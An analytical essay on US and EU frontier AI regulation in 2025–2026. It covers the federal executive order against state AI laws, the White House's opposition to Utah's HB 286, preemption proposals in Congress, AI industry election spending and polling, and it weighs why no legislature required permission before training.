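When President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, he said there was "only going to be one winner", probably the United States or China. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) adds that he said companies could not succeed if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states". He was also talking about data centers, which need permits, but no state was known to require approval of a frontier model.

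Republican leaders in Utah objected to state rules on AI development because such rules might encourage companies to leave the country (Cabrera, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, 2026). Even Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican who wanted states to regulate AI, was more willing to regulate products than training. "It's one thing if we're fighting China, and you're developing your model," he said, but selling sexualized chatbots to Utah's children was another (KUER, *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026).

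The federal order on cyber reviews is the clearest sign that such fears changed a legal text. Its review period reportedly fell from 90 days to 30 after Trump raised concerns about China. The review concerned release, so the change is little evidence of how such fears affect rules on training.

France, Germany and Italy had a similar concern about the EU's AI Act, and the final version gave codes of practice a formal role but kept its binding duties. In California, Newsom mentioned innovation among several objections when he vetoed SB 1047, so it is unclear how much it mattered. In New York, Hochul said she wanted to match California's law, and she is not known to have said that developers would otherwise leave.

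A company gains little by relocating if a law applies wherever its models are deployed. New York's RAISE Act, for example, covers models deployed in the state, so a developer that moved to Texas would still have to comply if it kept serving customers in New York. A training license tied to the location of the chips would be much easier to avoid, because the developer could train its models elsewhere.

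The argument about rivalry with China is harder to answer, because an American training license would delay American developers but not Chinese ones. The argument is weaker against review before release, since Chinese officials can also delay public launches.

### The federal campaign against state laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also sought to restrict federal funding, including broadband money, for states that did not comply with the planned national policy, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

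Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force in January. According to her memo, described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force planned to argue that state laws interfered with interstate commerce, conflicted with existing federal rules or were otherwise illegal. The order could not cancel a state law by itself. The task force had to persuade a court, or Congress had to preempt the state law by passing a federal law that displaced it.

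The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's law in April, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument concerned discrimination and would not obviously help a challenge to a frontier safety law.

The order did not stop New York or Illinois, which both enacted their frontier laws after it. The administration had more success in Utah.

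### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The bill used the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. PYMNTS put the maximum penalty at $1 million.

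Fiefia told a House committee that his bill would not affect AI development and would only ask companies to explain how they would keep children and the public safe, and to report incidents. The committee endorsed the bill 8–0 on 27 January (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo. The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration’s AI Agenda", but gave no legal reason and suggested no changes. A source told Axios that White House officials had spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and that nothing he could do would satisfy them.

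The order of events makes the memo's effect less certain than many accounts suggest. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the House put the bill on hold a few days after the memo. But the bill history in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) dates the hold to 5 February, a week before the memo. The earlier conversations with Fiefia could still have caused the hold, and the memo may have discouraged the House from lifting it. The House never voted on the bill, which died there on 6 March. Broadband Breakfast says it died in the Senate, which contradicts the bill history.

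Utah's leaders came close to confirming that the White House influenced the House's decision to abandon the bill. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand some of the administration's concerns about states writing national security into their laws. Senator Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, also said the White House had raised national security, but did not explain when reporters asked. Neither man is known to have said that the White House was the reason for the decision.

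White House officials then pressed lawmakers in other Republican-led states to change their AI bills, Axios reported in April. A group of Republican state lawmakers had already written a joint letter objecting to the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz (2026).

HB 286 would have left every decision about training and release to the companies. A bill requiring Utah's permission would presumably have met at least as much resistance from the White House. But the administration did not oppose all government control over AI, since in June it required Anthropic to get a license before giving foreigners access to two models. It may have objected to HB 286 partly because a state would be making the rules, as Schultz's remark about national security also suggests.

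Fiefia suffered no obvious political harm. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. By September Cox was asking Congress for mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protection, while Trump called concerns about AI a "HOAX" (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*).

### What preemption would do to a state license

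On 4 June 2026, before their FRONTIER Act, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment.

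That ban would cover a state license for training but might not cover one for release, which could count as a law on deployment. A document from Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They feared that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge a wide range of state laws in court.

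Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, with an exception for rules protecting minors. Broadband Breakfast calls these subjects the core of HB 286. The outlet's description of the clause does not mention licenses, so a state might argue that the clause does not cover training permits. A developer could reply that a permit based on safety documents and inspections is just a stricter version of the duties the clause bars. More protective state laws would survive under the revision that Trahan outlined in November.

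Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December, so they had not taken power from any state. But the possibility that Congress would soon override a licensing law could still discourage a legislature from spending a session on one.

### Developers' money and positions

Two large AI funding networks entered politics in the 2026 elections, both using super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded Leading the Future, which backed candidates who wanted a single national approach to AI regulation. Public First backed candidates who wanted stricter oversight and received a $20 million pledge from Anthropic in February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Meta announced another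 $65 million for state-level politics. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) later reported that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of the Public First network.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
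|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |
| Spending in Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate is not evidence of greater influence. Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost his primary for Congress in June and blamed AI "oligarchs". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) similarly describes him as buried by the industry's money. But Public First spent almost twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him, so money alone does not explain his defeat. Other legislators may still have learned from his defeat that an AI safety bill can attract well-funded opposition.

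OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed mainly about which government should regulate them and how strictly. OpenAI wanted only federal rules, while Anthropic supported the state laws in California and New York, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53. Neither company is known to have campaigned in 2026 for a rule requiring developers to get permission before training.

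Nearly all of this election spending came after California and New York had settled the texts of their laws, so it cannot explain what those laws contain. The best evidence that a company changed a bill's text is Anthropic's earlier part in the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047. No public document shows that industry groups caused Hochul's redraft of the RAISE Act.

### What voters asked for

Public opinion does not explain why legislators stopped at notification. The Pew Research Center found that 58% of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

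These polls are weak evidence of support for requiring permission, however, because pollsters did not ask whether officials should approve training runs. A voter who wants more regulation might be satisfied with an audit law or a power to shut down dangerous models.

Voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centers. A building permit is a real form of permission, because a city that refuses one can stop a company from training models there. But the permit concerns the building and its demands on the area, and the city does not decide which models the company trains once the data center is running.

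Some politicians have proposed going beyond notification. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress created a federal safety agency. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the ban on development as temporary. The bill is not known to require the new agency to approve each training run after the pause.

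The elections made stricter laws more likely but did not guarantee them. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Wiener won a seat in the House. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also now hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments. But most federal bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats, with 56 seats, would need at least four Republicans, and Trump could still veto the bill. Democratic state governments face neither obstacle, though federal preemption could later override their laws.

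### Which explanations fit which cases

| Explanation | Where the evidence is best | Where it fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional limits | A state license for training in another state | State rules on release, and the EU |
| Fear of losing developers or falling behind China | The shorter federal review, and parts of the EU compromise | New York and Illinois, where no known change of text depended on it |
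| Federal pressure on states | Utah | SB 1047 and the EU Act, which came before it, and Illinois, which legislated anyway |
| Lobbying by developers | The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 | Utah, where the known pressure came from the White House |
| Public opposition to regulation | None of the cases | Polls and elections that favored more regulation |

Concern about competition or innovation is the closest to a general explanation, because officials raised it in Brussels, Sacramento, Salt Lake City and Washington. The evidence for federal pressure is strong only in Utah.

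All five explanations concern bills that were already weaker than a permission requirement. Legislators may have avoided proposing such a requirement because they expected to lose, but that kind of caution rarely leaves a record. Wiener is a partial exception, since he said he had refused calls to require a state license before release. The other legislators may never have considered requiring permission.
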